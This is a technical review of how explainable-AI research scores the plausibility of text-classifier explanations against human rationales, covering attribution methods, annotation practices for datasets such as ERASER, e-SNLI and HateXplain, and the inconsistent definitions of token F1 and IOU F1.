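# Measuring the plausibility of explanations by agreement with human rationales

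## What does it mean for an explanation to be plausible?

A text classifier is a model that labels a piece of writing, such as marking a film review as positive or negative, without giving reasons for the label. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to supply those reasons. XAI researchers judge an explanation partly by its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people. They usually test this by comparing the words highlighted in the explanation with the words people pick out as evidence for the same label.

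*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of datasets of human explanations, includes a film review labelled negative. The review opens "this film is extraordinarily horrendous" and closes with the writer refusing to "waste any more words on it". A person looking for evidence for the label would mark "extraordinarily horrendous", and a thorough person would also mark "waste any more words on it". Suppose that a classifier also outputs "negative", and that a procedure for scoring each word's importance to that output ranks "horrendous" first and "film" second. Only "horrendous" appears in both the procedure's top two words and the phrase "extraordinarily horrendous".

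Whether marking "film" is a mistake depends on the classifier. It may really use the word, perhaps because "film" was more common in the negative reviews it was trained on and "movie" in the positive ones. In that case the scores are odd but accurate. Or the classifier may ignore "film", in which case the scoring procedure has gone wrong. Comparing the marks with a person's can't show which of these is true.

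### Human rationales and machine explanations

A human rationale consists of the parts of an input that a person marks as the evidence for a label. Some researchers prefer the term "highlights", and in fact-checking the usual word is "evidence". A rationale records the reasons a person gives for a label, which may differ from the reasons they chose it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites cognitive science experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

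An attribution method gives each input token (a word or piece of a word) a score for its importance to the model's output. The easiest way to get scores is to read off the weights from attention, a mechanism in many language models that computes a weight for each token when the model combines information from across the text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, that these weights apply to representations that already mix each token with its neighbours, so a high weight at the position of "film" need not mean that the word "film" mattered.

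Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes when each token's numerical representation changes very slightly. Some variants multiply the gradient by the input, and others average the gradients along a path from a blank baseline to the real input, as Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) explain in their paper on *EvalxNLP*, a software package for comparing attribution methods.

Perturbation methods need no access to the model's insides: they alter the input and record what happens to the output. The best known is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The weights of the linear model are the word scores. (*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation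 of Attribution Methods* (2022) puts LIME in a separate family, simplification, because of that last step.)

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that token joins the tokens already present, over every order in which the tokens could arrive. A two-word text has two orders, so each word's score is the mean of the changes it makes when it arrives first and when it arrives second. The number of subsets to check doubles with every extra token, so in practice the software approximates the values.

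A more direct way to get an explanation from a large language model is to ask it to explain its own answer. The explanation it writes or extracts in response is called a self-explanation. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had models label a film review and then, if the label was right, list the words in the review that supported it. This list is an extractive self-explanation, and it has the same form as a human rationale.

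A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences and can include facts that are not in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example from a dataset of sentence pairs. In one sentence, a white race dog runs on a track, and in the other, he runs around his yard. The pair is a contradiction, and the human explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Highlighting words in the two sentences could not state this fact. However, a free-text explanation has no marked words to compare with a person's, and Brandl and Eberle give this as their reason for using extractive explanations.

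### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most of this literature cites the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model", or more modestly, what the model used to reach its output. Some papers call plausibility "persuasiveness" and faithfulness "fidelity".

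An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each prediction and is trained on justifications written by people. The component learns to produce text that sounds like a person's reasons, but its training doesn't tie that text to what the classifier did.

They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an explanation that looked strange would at least give the judge a reason to doubt the prediction.

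Ribeiro and colleagues found the opposite case, a faithful but implausible explanation, when they examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. No person would mark "Posting" as evidence of atheism. A reader could easily believe that the classifier used the word, but would reject it as a reason for the label. Plausibility concerns this second judgement, which Wiegreffe and Marasović describe as how well people think a highlight supports the predicted label.

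Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness cannot be measured by asking people. If people understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation of it was accurate, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down correct explanations in advance and score a method against them. People asked to judge faithfulness will therefore judge whether the explanation makes sense to them, which is plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude correct labels from the test, because a good method must explain a model's errors as accurately as its successes, and correct labels introduce assumptions about what the model should have done. They exclude users' performance too, because explanations that merely look more sensible when the model is right would help users without describing the model.

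The argument is hard to rebut for a large neural network, but it is weaker for a model small enough to read. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A person who has a linear classifier's weights can check an explanation against them, but whether the person finds the explanation convincing plays no part in that check.

An explanation can seem plausible to people without accurately showing which words influenced the model's output. In an early experiment, *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) compared trained and non-trained attention weights in about 700 human judgements. People preferred the trained weights 34.7% of the time and the non-trained weights 18.0% of the time, and the rest were draws. But checking words in order of trained attention would have taken about 17 tries to reach the word with the most influence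 on the output, which was worse than the random baseline.

### Two senses of plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility by how convincing an explanation is, but many published plausibility scores measure agreement with human rationales. Brandl and Eberle define plausibility as the level of agreement between model and human rationales, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* defines it as how much an explanation overlaps with human reasoning. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) include both senses in *From Plausible to Actionable*, where they define plausibility as how convincing, or how aligned with human reasoning, an explanation appears.

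*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) follows the usual approach of starting with how convincing an explanation is, then formalising plausibility as the similarity between a human explanation and the AI's. People can judge that similarity directly, or a program can compute it from annotated data, and the paper treats the computed figure as an approximation of the human judgement. It cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new XAI methods. Of the 181 papers with any quantitative evaluation, 62 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

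The film review shows that an explanation can overlap heavily with a human rationale and still be implausible. The thorough person's rationale consists of eight words, "extraordinarily horrendous" and "waste any more words on it". An explanation that marks only "extraordinarily" and "any more words on it" would score high on any measure of overlap, because all six of its words are in the person's rationale and make up three quarters of it. But it makes almost no sense as a reason for a negative label, because it leaves out "horrendous" and "waste".

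A hastier person might mark only "extraordinarily horrendous", while an explanation marks "waste any more words on it". The overlap is zero, but most readers would still accept the explanation, since a reviewer who says that plainly disliked the film. Either phrase is enough to show that the review is negative, and the person and the explanation happened to mark different ones.

An agreement score also can't show that an explanation is more convincing than the human rationale, because the score is highest when the two are identical. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* cites work in computational social science in which people sometimes judged a language model's free-text explanations stronger than the crowdworkers' explanations that served as the reference. A measure of similarity to the reference would have scored the model's explanations lower for differing from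 it.

Judging an explanation by how convincing it is also has a weakness, because the result depends on who is being convinced. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis whose technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is faulty. Agreement scores also depend on a choice of person, but that choice is made earlier, when someone decides whose marks will serve as the reference. Their practical advantage is that researchers can use the same marks to score any number of new explanations, whereas they have to collect new ratings of how convincing each explanation is.

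### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

If human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. The two most widely used measures come from DeYoung and colleagues, who built on earlier work. Both measure how the model's confidence in its prediction changes when part of the input is removed.

Let x be the full input and r the explanation's rationale, that is, the words it marks. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives, on the full input, to the label it predicted. Let p(x without r) and p(r) be the probabilities it gives to that same label when the marked words are gone, and when only the marked words are left. Then:

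comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Suppose the classifier gives the film review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and the explanation marks "extraordinarily horrendous". Without those two words the probability drops to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. With only those two words it is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A large comprehensiveness suggests that the prediction depended on the marked words, and a small sufficiency suggests that those words were nearly enough to produce it. Both results count in favour of faithfulness. Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the marked words raises the probability of the predicted class.

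Attribution methods score every token but don't specify how many belong in the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues propose two solutions. The first keeps the top-scoring tokens, up to the average length of a human rationale in that dataset, so even this test of faithfulness depends partly on human annotations. The second repeats the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. Using the second approach, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093 on film reviews, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores.

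Some authors reverse the direction of sufficiency, and a reader who misses this will mistake bad scores for good ones. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define it as 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r)), which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. In one of their examples, one sentence has a man sitting on a couch and the other has him lying down. People marked only the two verbs, "sits" and "laying". Comprehensiveness was 0.999 and sufficiency, in the reversed form, was 0.002. The model gave its answer a probability near 1 with the full text, and near 0 both when the verbs were removed and when only the verbs were kept. In the form that DeYoung and colleagues use, where lower is better, the same sufficiency would be 0.998.

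Carton and colleagues attribute that result to the model, which had not learned that the two verbs conflict. Their other examples show other ways the measures can fail. In a Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, people had marked only one. Removing it barely changed the model's output, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. In a harmless comment, there was nothing to mark, so the human rationale was empty. Its sufficiency in the reversed form was still 0.971, close to perfect, because the model predicted "no attack" even for a blank input. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both measures against the model's output on an empty text. Dhaini and colleagues argue that deleting whole tokens gives inaccurate measurements, and use softer versions that only partly mask each token's representation.

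## How are human rationales collected?

Researchers first collected human rationales to train classifiers with fewer examples. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), one of the researchers highlighted the phrases that justified the existing positive or negative labels of 1,800 film reviews, about 8.5 phrases per review. They then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase removed, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

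The marks didn't need to be complete for this purpose. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators to mark "enough rationales to provide convincing support" for the label, and let them skim sections such as plot summaries. When only half of the 1,600 reviews had rationales, accuracy was still 91.7%. Zaidan and colleagues suspected that a "lazy annotator" would be preferable, because the most noticeable phrases are quick to find and may be the most useful for training. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), treated rationales as hints that an annotator chooses partly at random.

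Gaps matter much more when researchers use the same marks to grade explanations, because an explanation then scores lower for including good evidence that the annotator didn't mark. This use became standard with ERASER, for which DeYoung and colleagues put seven existing datasets into one format. They used the marks in each dataset as its reference rationales, the human rationales against which explanations are scored. The idea for ERASER's comprehensiveness measure also came from the copies that Zaidan and colleagues made.

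The seven datasets differ a lot in what people marked. The figures below are for the training sets.

| Dataset | Task | Mean length of each marked piece, in tokens | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Does a medical trial report a rise, a fall or no significant change? | 39.3 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 110.2 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 7.7 | 9.4% |
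| FEVER | Does a source support or refute a claim? | 31.3 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a reading question true? | 21.5 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 7.4 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 1.8 | 27.3% |

People marked whole sentences in FEVER and MultiRC, but single words in e-SNLI. An explanation that picks out the two decisive words in a 31-token FEVER sentence misses 29 tokens of the human rationale. The survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises against comparing word-level rationales with sentence-level ones.

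### What annotators are told to mark

The e-SNLI rules show how much instructions can shape a reference. The dataset covers natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" otherwise. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, mainly wanted written explanations, and had crowd workers highlight the essential words first to guide their writing. ERASER keeps the highlights but not the explanations.

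Workers had to mark at least one word in the premise for entailment, and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, a rule meant to stop them from confusing the two sentences. Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers to ignore parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats word for word.

One of their neutral pairs has a premise about a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman behind her, and a hypothesis about a young mother playing with her daughter. The worker explained that "child" doesn't imply "daughter" and "woman" doesn't imply "mother". Under the rules, the worker could mark "mother" and "daughter" but not "woman" or "child". If a classifier also compared "woman" with "mother", an explanation that accurately marked both words would lose points for "woman".

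Smaller changes in wording matter too. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had crowd workers mark words in the same 100 sentences from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, under seven sets of instructions. Some workers had to mark words that "support" the sentiment, and others words "critical for predicting" it. Some also saw sample annotations, with either single words or whole phrases marked. The most precise instruction was to mark a word if removing it would lower the worker's confidence in the label.

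Workers marked 21% of the words on average under the removal instruction and 45% when given whole phrases as examples. Stop words (common words such as "the" and "is") made up 10% of the marked words in the first case and 28% in the second.

Chiang and Lee then scored five attribution methods against each set of marks. With the phrase examples, a plain gradient method scored 0.41 and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, scored 0.34. With the removal instruction, the plain method scored 0.42 and integrated gradients scored 0.47. A researcher would have picked a different method depending on the instructions given to the human markers, even though the classifier and its explanations were the same in both comparisons. The sample is small, so the exact gaps may not hold in a larger one.

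Published datasets often lack annotation instructions. Chiang and Lee reviewed ERASER and could not find detailed instructions for the three datasets that DeYoung and colleagues re-annotated.

### Given labels and chosen labels

The e-SNLI annotators and the annotator of the 1,800 film reviews saw the correct label before they marked anything, so they were justifying a label that somebody else had chosen.

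Zaidan and colleagues also ran a small test in which four annotators chose the labels themselves. The annotators were 92% to 97% accurate, and most took about twice as long to give a label and rationales as to give a label alone. In a few cases, one annotator marked a passage as support for a positive label and another marked part of it as support for a negative one, as with a passage that begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A highlight alone therefore doesn't show which label the annotator thought the text supported.

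HateXplain (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, combines the two approaches. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label became the post's label. If that label was hateful or offensive, workers then highlighted the words that justified it. The researchers tried to send each post back to the workers who had labelled it, but this wasn't always possible, so some workers justified a label they had never chosen.

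Asking annotators for rationales can also change their labels. The survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues cites work in which annotators made fewer labelling mistakes when they had to give a rationale, probably because doing so made them think harder about each text.

### Enough evidence or all of it

DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to support the label, from comprehensive rationales, which contain all of it. These terms describe what people marked, unlike the scores with similar names in the previous section. The original film-review rationales were sufficient but often not comprehensive, so DeYoung and colleagues hired people to re-mark some of the reviews and include all the evidence.

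In the original validation reviews, annotators marked 7.5% of the text, in about 7.6 pieces per review. In 50 exhaustively marked reviews, they marked 19.1%, in about 11.8 pieces. For Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The two versions don't contain the same texts, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap suggests that the original marks left out more than half of the evidence that people would accept.

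DeYoung and colleagues count e-SNLI as more or less comprehensive, but Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) say in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* that it is not. The e-SNLI rules support the second view, since Camburu and colleagues accepted an explanation of a contradiction or a neutral pair even if it gave only one of the reasons.

If annotators mark all the evidence in a review that gives three separate reasons to like a film, an explanation that finds one good reason looks two-thirds incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence and then divide it into sets, each sufficient to support the label on its own and containing no unnecessary words. For example, the annotators divided the evidence in a review praising a film's "fresh dialogue, energetic music, and good-natured spunk" into three sets. The English sentiment texts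 had 2.1 sets on average. Dividing the evidence this way records what people would accept as evidence better than a single block of highlights does, but it takes far more work.

### Merging several annotators

Many reference rationales each come from a single annotator. Camburu and colleagues collected one annotation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. One medical professional marked each of the exhaustively annotated Evidence Inference documents.

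Researchers commonly combine the marks of several annotators by taking a majority vote on each token. Suppose three people mark the film review from the previous section. The first marks "extraordinarily horrendous", the second marks "horrendous" and "waste any more words", and the third marks "waste any more words on it". The majority rationale is "horrendous" and "waste any more words".

Majority voting works badly when annotators only have to mark enough evidence to justify the label. If three annotators each mark a different sufficient phrase, no token gets two votes and the merged rationale is empty.

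A soft rationale avoids this by scoring each token by the share of annotators who marked it. In the example, "extraordinarily" gets 1/3 and "horrendous" gets 2/3. Mathew and colleagues averaged the marks of two or three workers. To train classifiers on these scores, they rescaled them to sum to 1 for each post, with an adjustable setting that widened the gap between marked and unmarked words.

Chiang and Lee compared each explanation with each of the three annotators' rationales, instead of merging the rationales, and kept the best score. An explanation therefore scores well if it matches any one annotator.

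### Labels with nothing to mark

Some labels, such as "no personal attack", mean that something is absent. No particular word is evidence for such a label, so an annotator could reasonably mark every word or none.

Dataset builders differ in how they handle texts with no evidence to mark. Mathew and colleagues didn't ask for highlights on normal posts, which were the largest of their three classes at 7,814 posts. For training, they gave every word in such a post the same weight. DeYoung and colleagues removed FEVER's "not enough info" claims. Chiang and Lee rejected any annotation with no marked words, which is reasonable for film reviews but would force people to invent evidence for a harmless comment.

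Annotators can mark evidence for a negative finding if it is stated outright in the text. For example, a medical article may include a sentence reporting that a drug had no significant effect.

If a dataset has no rationales for one class, its plausibility scores describe only the other classes. HateXplain has no rationales for normal posts, so a high score on it shows only that a method's explanations of hateful and offensive posts resemble human rationales. The score doesn't measure how well the method explains why a post is normal, which a moderator might also need to know.

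### Crowd workers, trained annotators and experts

Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but the quality of their work varies. Chiang and Lee recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, and compared groups with different approval rates, meaning the share of their past work that clients had approved. On common-sense questions, about 17% of annotations from workers with approval rates above 80% had no marked words, compared with about 1.7% from workers with rates above 95%, although the instructions said that such work would be rejected. Even in the group above 95%, some workers marked only the first word of a text or marked scattered stop words and punctuation. Chiang and Lee eventually chose their workers by hand after a trial task.

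Mathew and colleagues also ran a trial and kept 253 of 621 workers, but they chose workers who labelled posts accurately, which is a different skill from marking evidence. A related study, *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), asked experienced crowd workers to rate written explanations. Their ratings agreed so poorly that the researchers trained research assistants to rate the explanations instead.

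Wang and colleagues had language students mark the rationales and senior annotators check them. The senior annotators scored each rationale on whether it was sufficient, free of unnecessary words and comprehensive. The team sent low-scoring rationales back to the students and discarded any that still failed after three rounds. They also tested the rationales by giving a language model only the marked words from the English sentiment texts. The model labelled 92.4% of the texts correctly, compared with 93.8% when given the full text.

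Some texts need expert annotators, so DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals for Evidence Inference. Each article cost about $13 and took about 31 minutes. For BoolQ, they paid crowd workers $1.50 for a task that took 21 minutes on average, a low rate that they say was unintended. Because the two groups marked different texts, we can't use these data to measure how much expertise improves a rationale. Experts can also differ in how much they mark. The survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues describes a legal dataset in which some experts used "holistic reasoning" and others "bare-minimum reasoning".

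### References drafted by machines

One way to cut these costs is to draft rationales automatically. In *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025) used grammar rules to mark words in about 21,000 chatbot requests. The rules select the main verb and words closely tied to it, such as its object. Three language experts then guessed the labels of 400 requests from the marked words alone and were right about 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the marked words are sufficient to identify the label, but it doesn't show that people would have marked the same words.

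Other researchers use a language model to write the draft. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, January 2026) released rationales for SST-2 and for CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, drafted the training rationales. It predicted each label and highlighted the words that justified it, and Mihaila kept only the cases where the label was right. The CoLA rationales cover only ungrammatical sentences, which avoids the question of what to mark in a grammatical one.

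It is less clear how people produced the test rationales. The main text says that two people annotated them independently, but the appendix says that two people independently verified a subset of Claude's drafts, 195 for SST-2 and 51 for CoLA. Someone who checks a draft doesn't have to find the evidence themselves, as they would with unmarked text, so they may accept any reasonable mark and never notice what is missing. Sharing a draft also tends to make two checkers agree with each other.

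This could favour explanations written by language models. In trials on SST-2, Claude marked 77% of the words that people had marked, but 42% of the words it marked were ones that people had left out. If checkers don't remove these extra words, the reference will be longer than one made by people, and another model that tends to mark the same extra words would score well for doing so.

Mihaila didn't test for this effect, but one result is reassuring. A small network trained only on the Claude-drafted rationales agreed with HateXplain's marks, which people made without a draft, better than any of thirteen other methods did. Model-drafted marks can therefore teach a system something about what people mark, but this doesn't show that they are a fair reference for judging other models. To test that, researchers would need people to mark the same texts from scratch, then check whether using those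 marks as the reference lowers the scores of language models' explanations more than those of other explanations.

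## How is overlap with a human rationale turned into a score?

Few explanations match a human rationale exactly, so researchers need a rule for giving partial credit. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too harsh, because one extra word breaks the match but usually doesn't change the meaning. For ERASER they chose token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC, which are more forgiving, and later papers commonly report the same three measures.

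In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked language models which words in a sentence pair from e-SNLI supported its label. The premise is "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball", the hypothesis is "There are ten children playing", and the label is contradiction. The human rationale consists of the words "Five" and "ten".

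Mistral-7B, a small open model, marked "Five children" and "ten children" (explanation A). GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model from OpenAI, marked "children" and "ten" (explanation B). Both sentences contain the word "children", and the calculations below assume that the one marked in B is from the premise.

### Token F1

Let E be the set of tokens in the explanation and H the set of tokens in the human rationale. The tokens in both sets are E ∩ H, and vertical bars stand for the number of tokens in a set. Then:

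precision = |E ∩ H| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ H| / |H|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Explanation A has four tokens, and two of them are in the human rationale, so its precision is 0.5. It includes everything the person marked, so its recall is 1 and its token F1 is 0.67. Explanation B has two tokens, and one of them is among the two the person marked, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Ranking A above B seems sensible, because A contains both of the conflicting numbers plus a harmless noun, while B leaves out one of the numbers.

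There are two ways to get a score for a whole dataset. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), which compares models' rationales with those of different groups of annotators, averages the F1 scores of the individual texts. The other way is to pool the tokens from all the texts and compute a single F1, which gives long texts more weight.

Suppose a dataset contains only the sentence pair, with explanation A, and a long review. In the review, a person marked 60 tokens and the explanation includes 40, with 10 in common, so the F1 is 0.20. Averaging F1 over the two texts gives 0.43, but pooling their tokens before computing F1 gives 0.23. ferret, a Python package for comparing attribution methods, can compute either figure and averages over texts by default.

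### Spans and IOU F1

Token F1 doesn't depend on whether the marked tokens are next to each other. IOU F1 does, because it compares spans, which are unbroken runs of marked tokens. Intersection over union (IOU) comes from computer vision, where researchers use it to compare regions of an image. For an explanation's span S and a human span T:

IOU = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The intersection over union (IOU) of two spans is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one. DeYoung and colleagues count a span from the explanation as matched if its IOU with any human span is more than 0.5. Precision is then the share of the explanation's spans that match, recall is the share of human spans that the explanation matches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

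In explanation A, "Five children" shares one token with "Five", and together the two spans cover two tokens, so their IOU is exactly 0.5. The same is true of "ten children" and "ten". A match requires an IOU above 0.5, so neither span matches and A's IOU F1 is 0. In explanation B, "ten" matches perfectly and "children" matches nothing, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. IOU F1 therefore ranks B above A, the reverse of the token F1 ranking.

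If the rule had been "at least 0.5", A would have scored 1. B's score could change just as easily. If GPT-4 Turbo's "children" refers to the word in the hypothesis, "ten" and "children" would form the single span "ten children", and B would also score 0.

The threshold is strictest for short human spans. If a person marks one word, one extra word prevents a match, but if they mark ten, an explanation can include all ten plus nine neighbouring words and still match, because 10/19 is more than 0.5. Most marked pieces in e-SNLI are a word or two long, so explanations that include a neighbouring noun or article will often fail to match.

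The threshold matters much less when rationales are whole sentences, because two different sentences in a text don't overlap. *FiD-Ex* (2020), which presents a system that selects sentences as its rationale, reports IOU F1 scores very close to those from an F1 that counts only exact sentence matches.

### The first ERASER results

DeYoung and colleagues used token F1 and IOU F1 to score hard-selection models, in which one component selects part of the text and another predicts the label from that part alone. One design, by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), trains the two components together and can learn from labels alone or from both labels and human rationales. The other main design, BERT-to-BERT, uses two copies of BERT, an early language model, and trains the selector on human rationales. Each cell below gives IOU F1 followed by token F1.

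| Dataset | Lei design, labels only | Lei design, with human rationales | BERT-to-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.455 / 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.052 / 0.134 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.012 / 0.322 | 0.124 / 0.285 | 0.075 / 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.218 / 0.234 | 0.835 / 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.271 / 0.456 | 0.416 / 0.412 |
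| CoS-E | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.255 / 0.331 | 0.389 / 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.261 / 0.379 | 0.693 / 0.692 | 0.704 / 0.701 |

These models are long out of date, but the table still shows how the two scores behave. On film reviews, adding human rationales to the training of the Lei design raised IOU F1 tenfold and lowered token F1. Either score alone would give the wrong idea of what this did. The extra training seems to have taught the model to select phrases of roughly the right shape, without making it better at finding the right words overall.

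BERT-to-BERT did best on FEVER, where people marked whole sentences, and badly on film reviews, where they marked short phrases. It could select only whole sentences on both datasets, so its selections from film reviews were bound to include many words that nobody had marked. The zeros for MultiRC and CoS-E come from failed training runs, so they don't show that the models had found different but reasonable evidence.

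### Different formulas for IOU F1

Some researchers compute IOU F1 by applying IOU to the whole set of marked tokens instead of to separate spans. Explanation A then has an IOU of 0.5, because it shares with the human rationale two of the four tokens that either one marks. Explanation B shares one of three, so its IOU is 0.33.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, print the following formula for IOU F1 in an appendix, with IOU computed on whole token sets:

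IOU F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU)

For A this is 1/1.5 = 0.67, and for B it is 0.67/1.33 = 0.50, the same as their token F1 scores. The two formulas always give the same score. If i is the number of shared tokens, the union has |E| + |H| − i tokens. Substituting this into the formula gives 2i / (|E| + |H|), and token F1 simplifies to the same expression.

Muscato and colleagues can't have used the printed formula for their results, because it would make IOU F1 equal to token F1, and they report an IOU F1 of 0.120 and a token F1 of 0.411 for the same model. They probably computed something closer to the thresholded measure described in their main text. Other papers that print this formula need the same check. If a paper's IOU F1 and token F1 columns are identical, it has reported the same measure twice.

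Software packages add further versions. A comment in ferret's code gives ERASER's definition for spans, but the code computes the IOU of the whole token sets, with no threshold and no F1. The *Evaluation Metrics* page of the documentation for EvalxNLP, a package by Dhaini and colleagues, defines IOU-F1 as the share of texts for which the IOU of the whole token sets is at least 0.5. Despite the name, the formula contains neither precision nor recall.

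Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, keep the spans but drop the threshold. For each span in the explanation, they find the highest IOU with any human span, and the average of these values is the precision. They get the recall by doing the same for each human span. The scores of the two explanations under all five rules are:

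| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Spans match if IOU is more than 0.5 (DeYoung and colleagues) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of each span's best IOU (Brinner and Zarrieß) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IOU of the whole token sets (ferret) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Whole-set IOU of at least 0.5 counts as 1 (EvalxNLP) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU) on whole sets (appendix of Muscato and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Depending on the rule, A's score can be anything from 0 to 1, and A can score higher than B, the same or lower. Some recent work keeps the original rule, such as Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's 2025 paper on chatbot requests, which requires an overlap of more than 0.5. But a reader comparing IOU F1 scores from two papers has to find out how each paper computed them, ideally from the code.

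### Choosing the top k tokens

Token F1 and IOU F1 need a list of marked words, so researchers usually keep only the k tokens that an attribution method scores highest. They choose k in several ways.

EvalxNLP takes the k highest-ranked tokens, where k is the average length of a human rationale in the dataset, and keeps only those with a positive influence on the output. ERASER sets k the same way when it tests faithfulness. This is simple, but it limits the score for any text whose human rationale isn't of average length. If all k tokens are kept and a person marked h tokens, the best possible token F1 is 2 × min(k, h) / (k + h). With k = 4, a method that ranks the evidence perfectly can score at most 0.67 on a text with two marked tokens and 0.50 on a text with twelve.

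Another option is to set k for each text to the number of tokens the person marked. A perfect ranking then scores 1, and precision, recall and F1 are equal. However, this supplies the method with the amount of evidence to mark, which isn't available for a text that nobody has annotated.

Fayyaz and colleagues measured how much a language model's score changes when it is told how many words to pick. They first asked models for supporting words without setting a number, then asked for exactly as many as the person had marked. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.43 on FEVER, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on e-SNLI. When a model chooses how many words to pick, a low score may therefore reflect the wrong number of words as well as the wrong words.

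Brinner and Zarrieß report F1 at the human count and averaged over 19 cuts, from the top 5% of tokens to the top 95%. The average doesn't depend on a single choice of k, but most of the cuts are the wrong size for any given text. If a person marked 31% of the words in a review, even a perfect ranking would average only about 0.68. This narrows the differences between scores. On film reviews, the gap between random scores and Brinner and Zarrieß's own method is 0.23 at the human count and 0.14 for the average.

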